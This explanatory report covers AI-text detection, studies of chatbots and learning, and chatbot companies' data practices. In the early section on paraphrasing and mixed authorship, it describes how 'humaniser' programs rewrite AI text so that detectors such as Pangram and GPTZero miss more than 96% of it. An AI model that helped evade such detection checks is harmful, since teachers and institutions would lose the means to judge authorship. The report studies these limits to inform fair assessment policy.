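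Unlike a style-based detector, a watermark relies on a signal that the chatbot's maker adds to the text. Before the model picks each word, a secret key divides the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured halves, and the software nudges the choice towards the favoured half. The division changes from word to word, so readers don't notice it, but somebody with the key can count the favoured words. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 would be favoured, give or take seven, so a count of 140 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. This evidence is much stronger than a guess from style, but it is available only if the student used a chatbot whose maker adds a watermark and lets schools check for it, and anyone can run an open model without one.

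### Paraphrasing and mixed authorship

All three methods depend on the exact words, so paraphrasing weakens them. It can replace predictable words with less predictable ones and remove the habits of style that a classifier learned, and it brings the count of favoured words back towards half. Programs called "humanisers" are sold to do this.

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested a humaniser, a program that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 abstracts of published papers in three ways each, then ran the results through two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. On the recent papers, Pangram missed 13.5% of the AI versions and GPTZero missed 38.4%. After the humaniser had rewritten them, both missed more than 96%. The humanised versions were longer and had a less varied vocabulary, and the researchers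 did not check whether they kept their original meaning. A student who uses a humaniser may therefore hand in a worse essay, but a detector is unlikely to catch it.

When a text mixes human and AI writing, there may be no right answer for a detector to find. One of the three rewrites started from the human abstract alone and improved its prose. Pangram flagged 64% of these versions for papers from 2013 to 2015 and 80% for papers from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues treat this rewrite as a stand-in for permitted help and conclude that an honest student who polishes with AI runs a greater risk than a cheat who uses a humaniser. The comparison is a bit unfair to the detectors, because the instructions allowed a full rewording, which goes well beyond correcting grammar and which some universities would call misconduct. Still, a detector's score can't show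 whose ideas an essay contains, and anyone enforcing a rule that allows polishing but forbids generating needs to know that.

Turnitin estimates what percentage of a text is AI-written. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test by Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic in Australia who also founded an AI company. He gave Turnitin 81 essays with known amounts of AI text. The score was often too high for essays that were 15–40% AI and consistently too low for those that were 70–100% AI. A student who used AI for one paragraph can therefore appear to have used it more than she did. Detectors are also less reliable on short passages. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reviews research in which they did poorly when human and AI sentences alternated or when people had edited the AI's sentences.

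### What a flag means

Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay, 100 of the essays are AI-written, and the detector catches 85 of those. The false positive rate, which is the share of honest essays that it wrongly flags, applies to the other 900:

| False positive rate | Honest students flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 94 | about 10% |
| 4% | 36 | 121 | about 30% |

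Even if a detector wrongly flags only 1% of human-written essays, about one flagged student in ten is honest. A tutor who hears "99% accurate on human writing" may think a flagged student is 99% certain to be guilty. The share of wrong flags grows when cheating is rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 essays were AI-written, more than a third of the flags would be wrong at the same 1% rate.

Students also write many essays. If a degree involves 24 and errors fall at random, a 1% false-positive rate would flag about one honest student in five at least once. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) reports this effect in applications to an American master's programme that asks for five essays. Pangram labelled 1.6% of the essays from 2021, before ChatGPT, as AI or mixed, but 7.2% of applicants had at least one essay labelled this way. If errors instead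 follow a student's style, fewer students get flagged, but the same ones get flagged repeatedly. One student told the ombudsman for English and Welsh universities that software had previously flagged another of their essays, and that the university had accepted they wrote it.

### Vendors' figures and independent tests

Turnitin says it keeps false positives under 1% and reports no AI score below 20%, accepting that it will miss some AI text as a result. According to Karr and colleagues, GPTZero and Pangram also advertise rates below 1%. Recent tests by other people mostly support these claims for writing that no AI has touched:

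| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isley and colleagues, admissions essays from 2020–22 | GPTZero | 0.1–0.3% | Not tested |
| Same essays | Pangram | 0.1% or less; 1.4–2.8% if "mixed" counts as a flag | Not tested |
| *Large Language Model Turnover*, 5,000 scientific abstracts | Pangram | 0.02% | 26.5–45.2%, depending on the field |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–15 | Pangram | 0% | 19.4%; 98.5% after a humaniser |
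| Same abstracts | GPTZero | 0% | 44.2%; 96.0% after a humaniser |
| *Synthetic Sources?*, 200 human texts | Pangram and GPTZero | 0% | 0% |
| Atamhenwan's 81 essays | Turnitin | 0% | Wrong percentages for mixed essays |

The third row, from *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), is the most informative because the sample is so large. Pangram wrongly flagged one abstract out of 5,000. At that rate, only about one in six batches of 900 honest essays would contain a false flag. But Pangram missed between a quarter and a half of the AI-rewritten abstracts, depending strongly on which version of a model had rewritten them. A university that tested a detector last year therefore doesn't know how well it detects text from this year's chatbots.

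The samples behind the perfect scores are too small to rule out occasional errors. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors in 200 human texts, but a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would have a one-in-twenty chance of the same result. Even if all 81 of Atamhenwan's essays had been written by humans, a result with no errors would be consistent, by the same standard, with a true error rate as high as 3.6%.

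Good detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them human. Some other detectors are far worse. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that researchers had written in English as a second language before ChatGPT's release, and found false positive rates from 0% to 100%. A teacher who pastes an essay into an untested website doesn't know that site's false positive rate.

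### Non-native writers

The best-known figure about AI-text detectors, that they flag 61% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated, comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, reprinted in Liang's *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The study tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test, and 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The detectors were nearly perfect on the American essays. The 61% is their average on the TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The essays that all seven flagged had especially low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their words, probably because learners with small vocabularies use common words.

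People still quote this important finding about the detectors of early 2023 as if it described current ones. Goldbach (2026) did so this November in the *Newsweek* article *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*.

Al Ali and colleagues tested the idea in Czech and found the opposite for perplexity. Learners' essays were less predictable than those of native-speaking schoolchildren, because mistakes in Czech's complicated word endings raise perplexity more than simple vocabulary lowers it. They found no systematic bias in three kinds of detector. Their method did reproduce the lower perplexity of Liang's English essays, so the earlier result was not a fluke, but it seems to depend on the language and on how far a detector relies on perplexity.

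For English, the better evidence on current tools comes from Isley and colleagues, who found no sign that GPTZero falsely flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. All were applying to a competitive master's programme, so the result may not hold for first-year students with weaker English. Park and colleagues also give reason for caution. They compared over 135,000 manuscripts with versions corrected by professional human editors, and found that the corrections raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 25% of the older originals and 32% of the edited versions. The study had no native writers for comparison, and one of the researchers works for the editing company, but the finding is hard to explain unless some detectors respond to how polished the writing is.

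Students who write in a second language have more reason to use AI for translation or wording, and Karr and colleagues' results suggest that detectors flag this kind of help. The older, broader claim that a good commercial detector will flag most essays by non-native writers is no longer credible.

### What universities, ombudsmen and courts have decided

Institutions differ on whether to use AI detectors, but largely agree that a detector's result alone doesn't prove misconduct. The University of Melbourne still uses Turnitin's tool, but its page *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* says that the result cannot be the only evidence for an allegation. Washington State University's *Cancellation of Turnitin AI detection software* (2026) explains why the university stopped using the tool. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases before its hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible"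 because the instructor had offered no evidence except the detector's result. These findings mean that the allegations were unproven, not that the students were innocent.

Staff may not follow a university's written rules on AI detectors. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents that Bergin (2025) describes in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*. The university says that these figures are substantially overstated, that it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that it immediately dismissed any based only on Turnitin's detector. But emails obtained by the Australian broadcaster ABC suggest that it regularly relied on the detector's report alone. A nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, and her transcript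 read "results withheld" while she applied for jobs. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

Students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, or OIA. Its *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university. Staff should weigh a detector's report against other evidence, show it to the student, and consider whether they are biased against the style of somebody who is disabled or has a different first language. The cases published with the note show how these principles work:

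- An international student had a viva long after handing in the work, and the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) found the complaint justified. The student had argued that the delay affected their recall.
- A student told a panel that they had looked up synonyms on Google, and the panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, reports that the university had never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA upheld only part of the complaint, because a separate finding of collusion was reasonable.
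- A postgraduate accused of inventing references supplied the real sources and earlier drafts. The university agreed to reconsider after the OIA said it had not explained its reasoning, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*.

American courts have also looked mainly at procedure. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Supreme Court, Nassau County, 2026), a first-year student with autism had submitted a history essay that Turnitin scored as 100% AI. His parents ran it through two other detectors, which scored it at 0%. The university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop, and the official who had issued that decision also rejected his appeal. The judge annulled the finding. She noted that a later email from the professor had undermined the accusation, that the student had been denied an adviser, and that the official had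 ignored the other two detectors. Newsday reported that Adelphi had called Turnitin "reliable, accurate and an important tool", but the judge did not rule on whether it was.

*U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the court upheld the University of Minnesota's expulsion of a student, finding substantial evidence that included teachers' opinions that the exam answers showed signs of AI. *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), a list of American cases kept by the company GradPilot, lists no court ruling as of June 2026 that a detector is unlawful in itself.

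### One signal, or none

Supporters of detectors can point out that people are worse at spotting AI text. Markers at Reading missed nearly all the AI scripts. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers how likely each essay was to be AI-written. Given one AI and one human essay, as classified by GPTZero, the officers rated the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written only about 70% of the time. Josh Johnston of Turnitin says a flag should start a conversation, and the example with a 4% false positive rate gives this some support. Giving a 15-minute viva to the 121 flagged students would take 30 hours, against 250 hours for all 1,000. If the vivas cleared nine in ten of the honest students flagged and confirmed AI use by eight in ten of the others, there would be about four wrongful findings and 68 correct ones.

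That calculation assumes that the viva and the detector are wrong about different students. A nervous student with imperfect English might do badly in both. A second detector is a poorer check than a viva or a set of drafts because it relies on the same surface features of the text and may repeat the first one's errors.

Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism software, argues for abandoning detectors. A match with a copied source gives an accused student something to dispute, but a detector gives only an unexplained number. Brown University's *AI detection and limitations* adds that a detector can't determine how a student used AI, even when it correctly flags that they did. The Daily Dot's *Student Accused Of Using AI Turns The Tables On Professor's Own Paper* (2026) reports that a graduate student posted on Reddit in September 2026 that a detector had flagged both their thesis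 chapter and a paper by the professor who accused them. The two scores don't show whether either of them used AI.

The strongest practical objection to using a detector as "one signal among several" is that its result tends to decide the case, as it apparently did at Australian Catholic University. Because students can use humanisers to evade detection, detectors also mostly catch those who didn't try to hide anything, including some who thought their use of AI was allowed. The case for abandoning detectors is therefore strong for coursework where a university permits some AI help. Where it bans AI completely, a flag from a well-tested detector is a reasonable ground for asking to see drafts. Accusations would continue without detectors, though, because a tutor who finds an essay suspiciously fluent will still act on that feeling, and nobody has measured how often that tutor wrongly suspects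 human-written work.

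## Whether chatbot use weakens learning

Some teachers who post about chatbots worry more about what students fail to learn when a chatbot does their work than about catching cheats. Yüce and colleagues found this worry mainly in forums for schoolteachers and professors, some of whom describe students who can no longer program.

Gaba and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education*, compared how teachers and high-school students write about generative AI. They searched five Reddit forums from December 2022 to December 2024 for terms such as "AI homework" and "AI detector". They then used GPT-4 to remove irrelevant posts and label the remaining 3,789. Most came from r/teachers, and 816 from two forums where teachers, students and others all post.

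| What the post says or implies | r/teachers (2,769 posts) | r/teenagers and r/highschool (204 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| AI harms learning | 55.2% | 39.7% |
| AI helps learning | 32.2% | 12.8% |
| Both | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Neither | 20.0% | 49.5% |
| Mentions AI detectors | 20.4% | 31.9% |

Half of the students' posts take no position on learning, and many are about accusations and grades instead. Gaba and De Cristofaro describe teachers as weighing benefits against harms, but only 7.4% of the teachers' posts mention both. The mix of views comes mostly from separate posts that take opposite sides. One teacher who tries to combine the two has given up on stopping students from using chatbots and hopes to "teach them how to use it as a tool and not a crutch".

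These percentages are rough. Two people who labelled the same 100 posts agreed only moderately on which ones said that AI harms learning (a kappa of 0.42), and search terms such as "AI cheating" skew the sample towards posts about problems. The student figures come from only 204 posts, though the gap between 32% and 13% is too wide to be due to sampling chance.

### Practice lost and practice gained

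Suppose a pupil has to solve 3x + 7 = 22. She must decide to subtract 7 from both sides, then divide by 3, and perhaps check her answer by putting it back into the equation. After ten such problems she is quicker and knows which step she tends to get wrong. If a chatbot solves the equation for her, she has the correct answer, x = 5, but has practised none of these steps. She may still feel she understands the method, because a worked solution is easy to follow.

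A chatbot can also add practice. A pupil prompted to work out what to subtract from both sides of an equation may keep going when she would otherwise have given up. The chatbot can point out a mistake immediately, while a teacher might not mark the work until the following week. The same language model can add practice or replace it, depending on its instructions and on what the pupil asks for. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers need to test students afterwards without the chatbot.

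### The Turkish mathematics trial

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. About fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions each. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then pupils practised on set problems and took a closed-book exam with very similar ones.

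Only the practice period differed between classes. Some worked with their textbooks and notes. Others got laptops with GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, or with GPT Tutor. The hidden instructions in GPT Tutor contained the correct solutions and pupils' common mistakes, and told the model to give hints instead of answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores, shown here out of 100:

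| Group | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised pupils' practice scores by 48% but lowered their exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor, which gave hints, more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged. The hints therefore prevented the harm, but pupils learned no more with them than with a textbook.

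The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and the model answered correctly only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils did worse on the exam mainly because they relied on the chatbot instead of working through the problems. There was little sign that wrong answers had misled them, since the harm to exam scores was not clearly greater on the kinds of problem where the model made the most reasoning errors. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which makes copying their answers more tempting.

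Pupils with GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. Students' posts saying that a chatbot helped their learning, or did not harm it, are therefore weak evidence of its effect.

The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial measures what pupils learned in a single session, not what they knew at the end of the year. The textbook classes had no laptops, but distraction by laptops is unlikely to explain the loss, because the GPT Tutor classes had them too, without the same loss.

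### What a standard deviation means

Because trials use different tests, researchers usually report effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. When scores follow a bell-shaped curve, about two-thirds of students fall within one standard deviation of the average. The calculation is:

effect = (average score with the chatbot − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation

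In the Turkish trial, GPT Base lowered pupils' exam scores by 5.4 points, or about 0.19 standard deviations, based on the textbook group's standard deviation of 27.7 points. A loss of that size would move a pupil from scoring higher than half the group to scoring higher than about 42% of it. For comparison, trials of human tutoring find an average gain of about 0.3 standard deviations.

### Gemini in Sierra Leone

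Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose 24 of the 48 mathematics classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning in half their lessons for eight weeks. Guided Learning mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions. Students in these classes worked in pairs on a shared device, and their teacher set the starting questions and led a discussion afterwards. The other classes had ordinary lessons from teachers who had received the same one-day training.

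An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The plausible range is 0.03 to 0.49, from almost no gain to a very large one. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of experiments, 1,637 students took the final test, so about 7% of those enrolled did not.

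Stronger students gained more. Google and Fab AI estimate that a student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. A class average can therefore rise while the weakest students hardly benefit.

The report equates the average gain to 1.2–1.7 years of extra learning, based on typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That conversion makes the gain sound larger than it would elsewhere. In a study of an AI tutor called Goblins in Arizona, which Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes, the organisation that commissioned the research equated 0.11 standard deviations to three months. At that rate, the Sierra Leone gain would be about seven months. (The Arizona figure also compares pupils who chose to use the tutor more with those who used it less, so it may reflect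 motivation.)

The trial tested Gemini together with pair work, prepared questions and class discussion. Giving the other classes the same activities, with printed worksheets instead of Gemini, would have shown how much of the gain came from the chatbot.

### Little use in Tennessee and Maryland

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools with pupils who were behind in mathematics. In each school, the researchers randomly assigned one or two grades to practise on the website Khan Academy during daily remedial sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was available throughout and would not give answers. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

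The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, measured against the spread of scores among all pupils in the schools. The same second-year gain is 0.08 by this measure but 0.12 when measured against the narrower spread among remedial pupils.

Khanmigo probably contributed little. Previous research implies that pupils gain about as much from the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without the tutor. Nearly all pupils tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the others were bare numbers, clicks on suggested prompts, or messages such as "idk". Khan Academy made the chat window open by default in January 2026, but how often pupils wrote to it did not detectably change. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat,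 an education news site, that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way".

A university trial found a large effect in the opposite direction, although students used the chatbot even less. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add an assistant, based on GPT-4o and the course materials, to their classes. The other 15 taught the same or similar courses without it. Where both groups taught the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower. Their recorded participation in online activities, such as discussions and quizzes, was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

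Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29, a drop that was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Liu and colleagues estimate that grades fell more than twice as much for students who were the first in their family to attend university as for other students.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those used it for only one session. He doubts that so little use could cause so large a loss. If the whole effect came from these students, they would each have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the bottom 1%.

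The assistant could have affected students who never used it. In the newsletter article *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, which is critical of AI in schools, L O L G O P (2026) suggests that the assistant's presence made AI use seem expected or permissible and so changed how students worked. Students may also have taken part less online for other reasons. With only 30 instructors, chance differences in teaching or marking between the two groups are another serious possibility.

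The trial also provides little evidence about AI tutoring. Nearly three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. The assistant gave direct answers unless an instructor changed the setting, and only two instructors ended the term with it in tutoring mode.

### Why the results point in different directions

Using a chatbot that gives answers does not always weaken learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without ordinary AI tools. All the students then took tests without help, immediately and a week later. In the March version of the paper, with 210 students, they reported that AI access raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations and that the gain was still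 there a week later.

| Trial | Comparison group | Measure of learning | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Practised with textbooks and notes | Exam straight after practice | −0.19 |
| Same trial, GPT Tutor | Practised with textbooks and notes | Exam straight after practice | −0.01 |
| Google and Fab AI | Ordinary mathematics lessons | Outside organisation's test | +0.26 |
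| Oreopoulos and Low | Usual remedial sessions, often with software | School district's test | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| Liu and colleagues | Same courses without the assistant | Final course grade | −0.37 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Wrote the essay without AI | Tests on the topic | +0.25 |

The most useful distinction is probably whether the chatbot does the part of the task that the test measures. In Turkey, GPT Base solved the same kind of problem that pupils later had to solve alone. Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent less time writing and more time looking for information, and these students were later tested on their knowledge of the topic. A student can learn more about a topic while losing writing practice, so a writing test might have given a less favourable result.

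Guidance also matters. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, gave econometrics students at a Chilean university an AI assistant made for their course. Encouraging them to use it did not improve their midterm results, but guidance on how to use it improved their final exam results. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, found the most encouraging results on a later test when AI help was part of an exercise that pupils had to repeat until they mastered it, though the gains were only marginally significant.

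Teachers can also design better uses of AI for their own courses. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59.

The comparison group affects the result too. A chatbot that helps students more than a textbook does may be no better than an experienced tutor or good practice software. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, improved equally with AI and human tutors. However, the study's definition of "equally" allowed a difference of up to 0.25 standard deviations, about as large as the whole gain in Sierra Leone.

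Course grades are a poor measure of learning because chatbots can do some of the work being graded. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026), a study of more than 500,000 university grades, includes this argument. Grades can rise while students learn less, or fall when an instructor marks more strictly. Most university students can use ChatGPT on their own phones, so a comparison group without the university's assistant can still use AI.

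### The brain-activity study

Many people cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab, as evidence that ChatGPT harms thinking. Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 adults to write short essays while an EEG cap recorded their brains' electrical activity. Eighteen people used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used neither. Connections between brain regions were weakest in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had difficulty quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups.

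Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. The former ChatGPT users still showed weaker connections than people who had practised writing unaided in three sessions. But they were writing unaided for the first time in the study, so inexperience could explain the difference.

In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues criticised the small sample, the EEG analysis and the difficulty of reproducing the results. Weaker connections plausibly reflect people putting less effort into an essay when a chatbot writes much of it, but they don't show brain damage or that the person will think less well later. The quoting result is easier to interpret, since people naturally remember less of a text they did not write, but it does not measure writing skill.

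### What education bodies concluded

A Stanford University review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found that only 20 of about 800 studies of AI in schools could establish cause and effect, according to L O L G O P. The review reported that pupils who practised with general-purpose chatbots did worse on closed-book tests than those who used textbooks. This closely matches the Turkish result, so the review and the trial should not count as independent evidence. The same article describes the review as more hopeful about AI that helps teachers prepare lessons and diagnose pupils' difficulties.

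Giving teachers AI made pupils less motivated in a trial in Turkey with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils, according to FutureEd, an American education think tank. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the mathematics trial, suspects that teachers used AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own.

In its *Digital Education Outlook 2026*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reached a similar view to Stanford's. It warned that general-purpose chatbots can improve students' work without improving their learning, and saw more promise in tools designed for teaching.

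Good design helps only if students use the tool. According to the LA School Report, a Stanford centre found that pupils in one district used an AI tutoring programme for about two minutes a week and those in another for about five, while their schools expected an hour.

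## What chatbot companies do with conversations

Privacy worries about chatbots concern what companies do with the words people type. Social media users ask what else the companies collect, who reads it, whether it is used to train models or sell advertising, and whether deleted conversations are actually erased. Companies' terms and court papers answer some of these questions, but others have no answer that an outsider can check.

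### Collection and human review

People get suspicious when a chatbot mentions personal details they never gave it. Ali and colleagues quote two posters who suspected ChatGPT of tracking them, one because it had guessed their town and the other because it had named their university. Ordinary explanations are more likely. Every website receives a visitor's IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and indicates its rough location. A chatbot may also draw on earlier chats, or on clues the user forgot giving.

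Chatbots can infer personal facts from ordinary messages, which is a better reason to worry than a phone's GPS. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, in both states that ban abortion and states that allow it. When the interviewers raised the subject, all 18 said that a chatbot could work out facts about them, such as whether they were pregnant or wanted more children. Eleven had typed in personal details, including symptoms and the dates of their periods. Chatbots encouraged this by asking follow-up questions, such as how long a pain had lasted, which search engines don't do.

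OpenAI's staff and contractors can read users' chats in some cases, as some posters fear. Google told users of Bard (now Gemini) that human reviewers processed their conversations, and one poster complained that ChatGPT gave no such warning. People can also read chats on business plans. A user who had studied the terms of OpenAI's Team plan pointed out that the company wouldn't train on the data, but that people, including some outside OpenAI, could still view it.

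People who use ChatGPT for mental health support often assume that HIPAA, the American health privacy law, protects what they type, according to earlier research cited in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The law covers healthcare providers, insurers and firms that handle records for them, but it doesn't normally cover what a patient types into an ordinary chatbot. Posters who object to doctors pasting patients' records into ChatGPT have a stronger case, because HIPAA does apply to the doctors.

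### Training is usually on

A common complaint on r/ChatGPT is that OpenAI trains on people's chats unless they object. Ali and colleagues confirmed that training and memory were both on by default in 2025. They call this a dark pattern, meaning a design that steers people towards the choice that suits the company. Consumer terms at two of OpenAI's main rivals were similar by the end of that year:

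| Company | Training on consumers' chats | How long the company keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | On unless the user turns it off | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days |
| Anthropic (Claude) | The user chooses, on a screen with the switch already set to "on" | Up to five years with training on, 30 days with it off |
| Google (Gemini) | On unless the user turns off saved activity | 18 months by default; 72 hours with saved activity off; up to three years for chats that a reviewer has read |

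Google's three-year rule matters most to people who want to delete a message they regret, because the company separates reviewed chats from the user's account and deleting the account's history doesn't remove them. All three companies exclude business customers' chats from training by default, so employees have a good reason to use their employer's account for work documents.

Companies also change their terms. Anthropic did not train on consumers' chats by default until it introduced a new choice in August 2025, so Claude users who relied on the old rule had to notice a pop-up to learn of the change. One ChatGPT user said a policy update had switched their setting back to "yes". Others cannot confirm that report, but any user can check their own setting.

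Some posters believed that opting out of training would also turn off their chat history. This was once true, and it penalized users for choosing privacy, but OpenAI has since separated the two settings. Other posters blamed opting out for broken scrolling, a missing voice feature or trouble logging in. Ali and colleagues found no difference in features between accounts with training on and accounts with it off.

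### Italy's case against ChatGPT

Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't override. The Italian case was the best chance to find out whether OpenAI had a legal basis when it launched ChatGPT, but the case ended without settling the question.

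The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, opened its inquiry after press reports of the bug that exposed other people's chat titles on 20 March 2023, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days after the bug, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it suspended that order and told the company to make changes. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that ChatGPT came back after OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave Europeans a form to refuse the use of their data for training. OpenAI also introduced an age check.

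In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. It accused the company of training its models without first identifying a legal basis, poorly explaining its use of data, having no system for checking users' ages, and failing to report the March bug. It also said OpenAI had not run a publicity campaign the Garante had ordered in 2023.

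OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision. Its reasoning concerned which country's regulator was in charge. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main office in the European Union answers to that country's regulator for data processing that affects several member states. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so each national regulator could act. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante began formal proceedings, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base.

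The Garante argued it could still punish offences that were over by that date, and said it had sent its material on continuing offences to Ireland. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead regulator if the company sets up its main office before a final decision. The Garante had pointed out that the opinion dealt "mainly" with continuing offences, but the judge took that word to mean it covered others too. Since the final decision came in November 2024, the case should have gone to Ireland.

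PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* stresses that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The ruling therefore doesn't clear the company, but people can no longer cite the fine as proof that ChatGPT broke the law. The rule has a sensible purpose, sparing companies contradictory orders from different countries, but it also lets a company already under investigation move the case by opening an office elsewhere.

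*Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) reports that no other European regulator had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch when the court annulled the Garante's fine. It describes the Garante's findings as hard to dispute on their merits and credits the 2023 ban more than the fine. The ban brought the opt-out, a clearer privacy notice and the age check within weeks, and it affected everyone who used ChatGPT in Italy. The court annulled the fine after about sixteen months.

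### Erasing one person from a model

The GDPR also gives people a right to erasure, which lets them ask a company to delete their personal data if, for example, the company no longer needs it, has used it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. The company can refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data for a legal claim. Posters who say ChatGPT can't honour this right have identified a real technical problem with the model, but not with the chat history.

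Deleting a stored chat means finding a record and removing it. A trained model has no such record, because training spreads the influence of each text over a very large number of weights, and each adjustment depends on the ones before it. A toy model with a single weight shows the difficulty. Suppose that the weight starts at 0 and that each example pulls it halfway towards the example's own value:

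new weight = old weight + 0.5 × (example − old weight)

Anna's example is 8, so it moves the weight from 0 to 4. Ben's example is 4, so the weight stays at 4. Anna then asks for her example to be erased. Without it, Ben's example would have moved the weight from 0 to 2, so the correct weight is now 2. Subtracting the 4 points that Anna's example added would wrongly leave 0, because her example also changed how much the model learned from Ben's.

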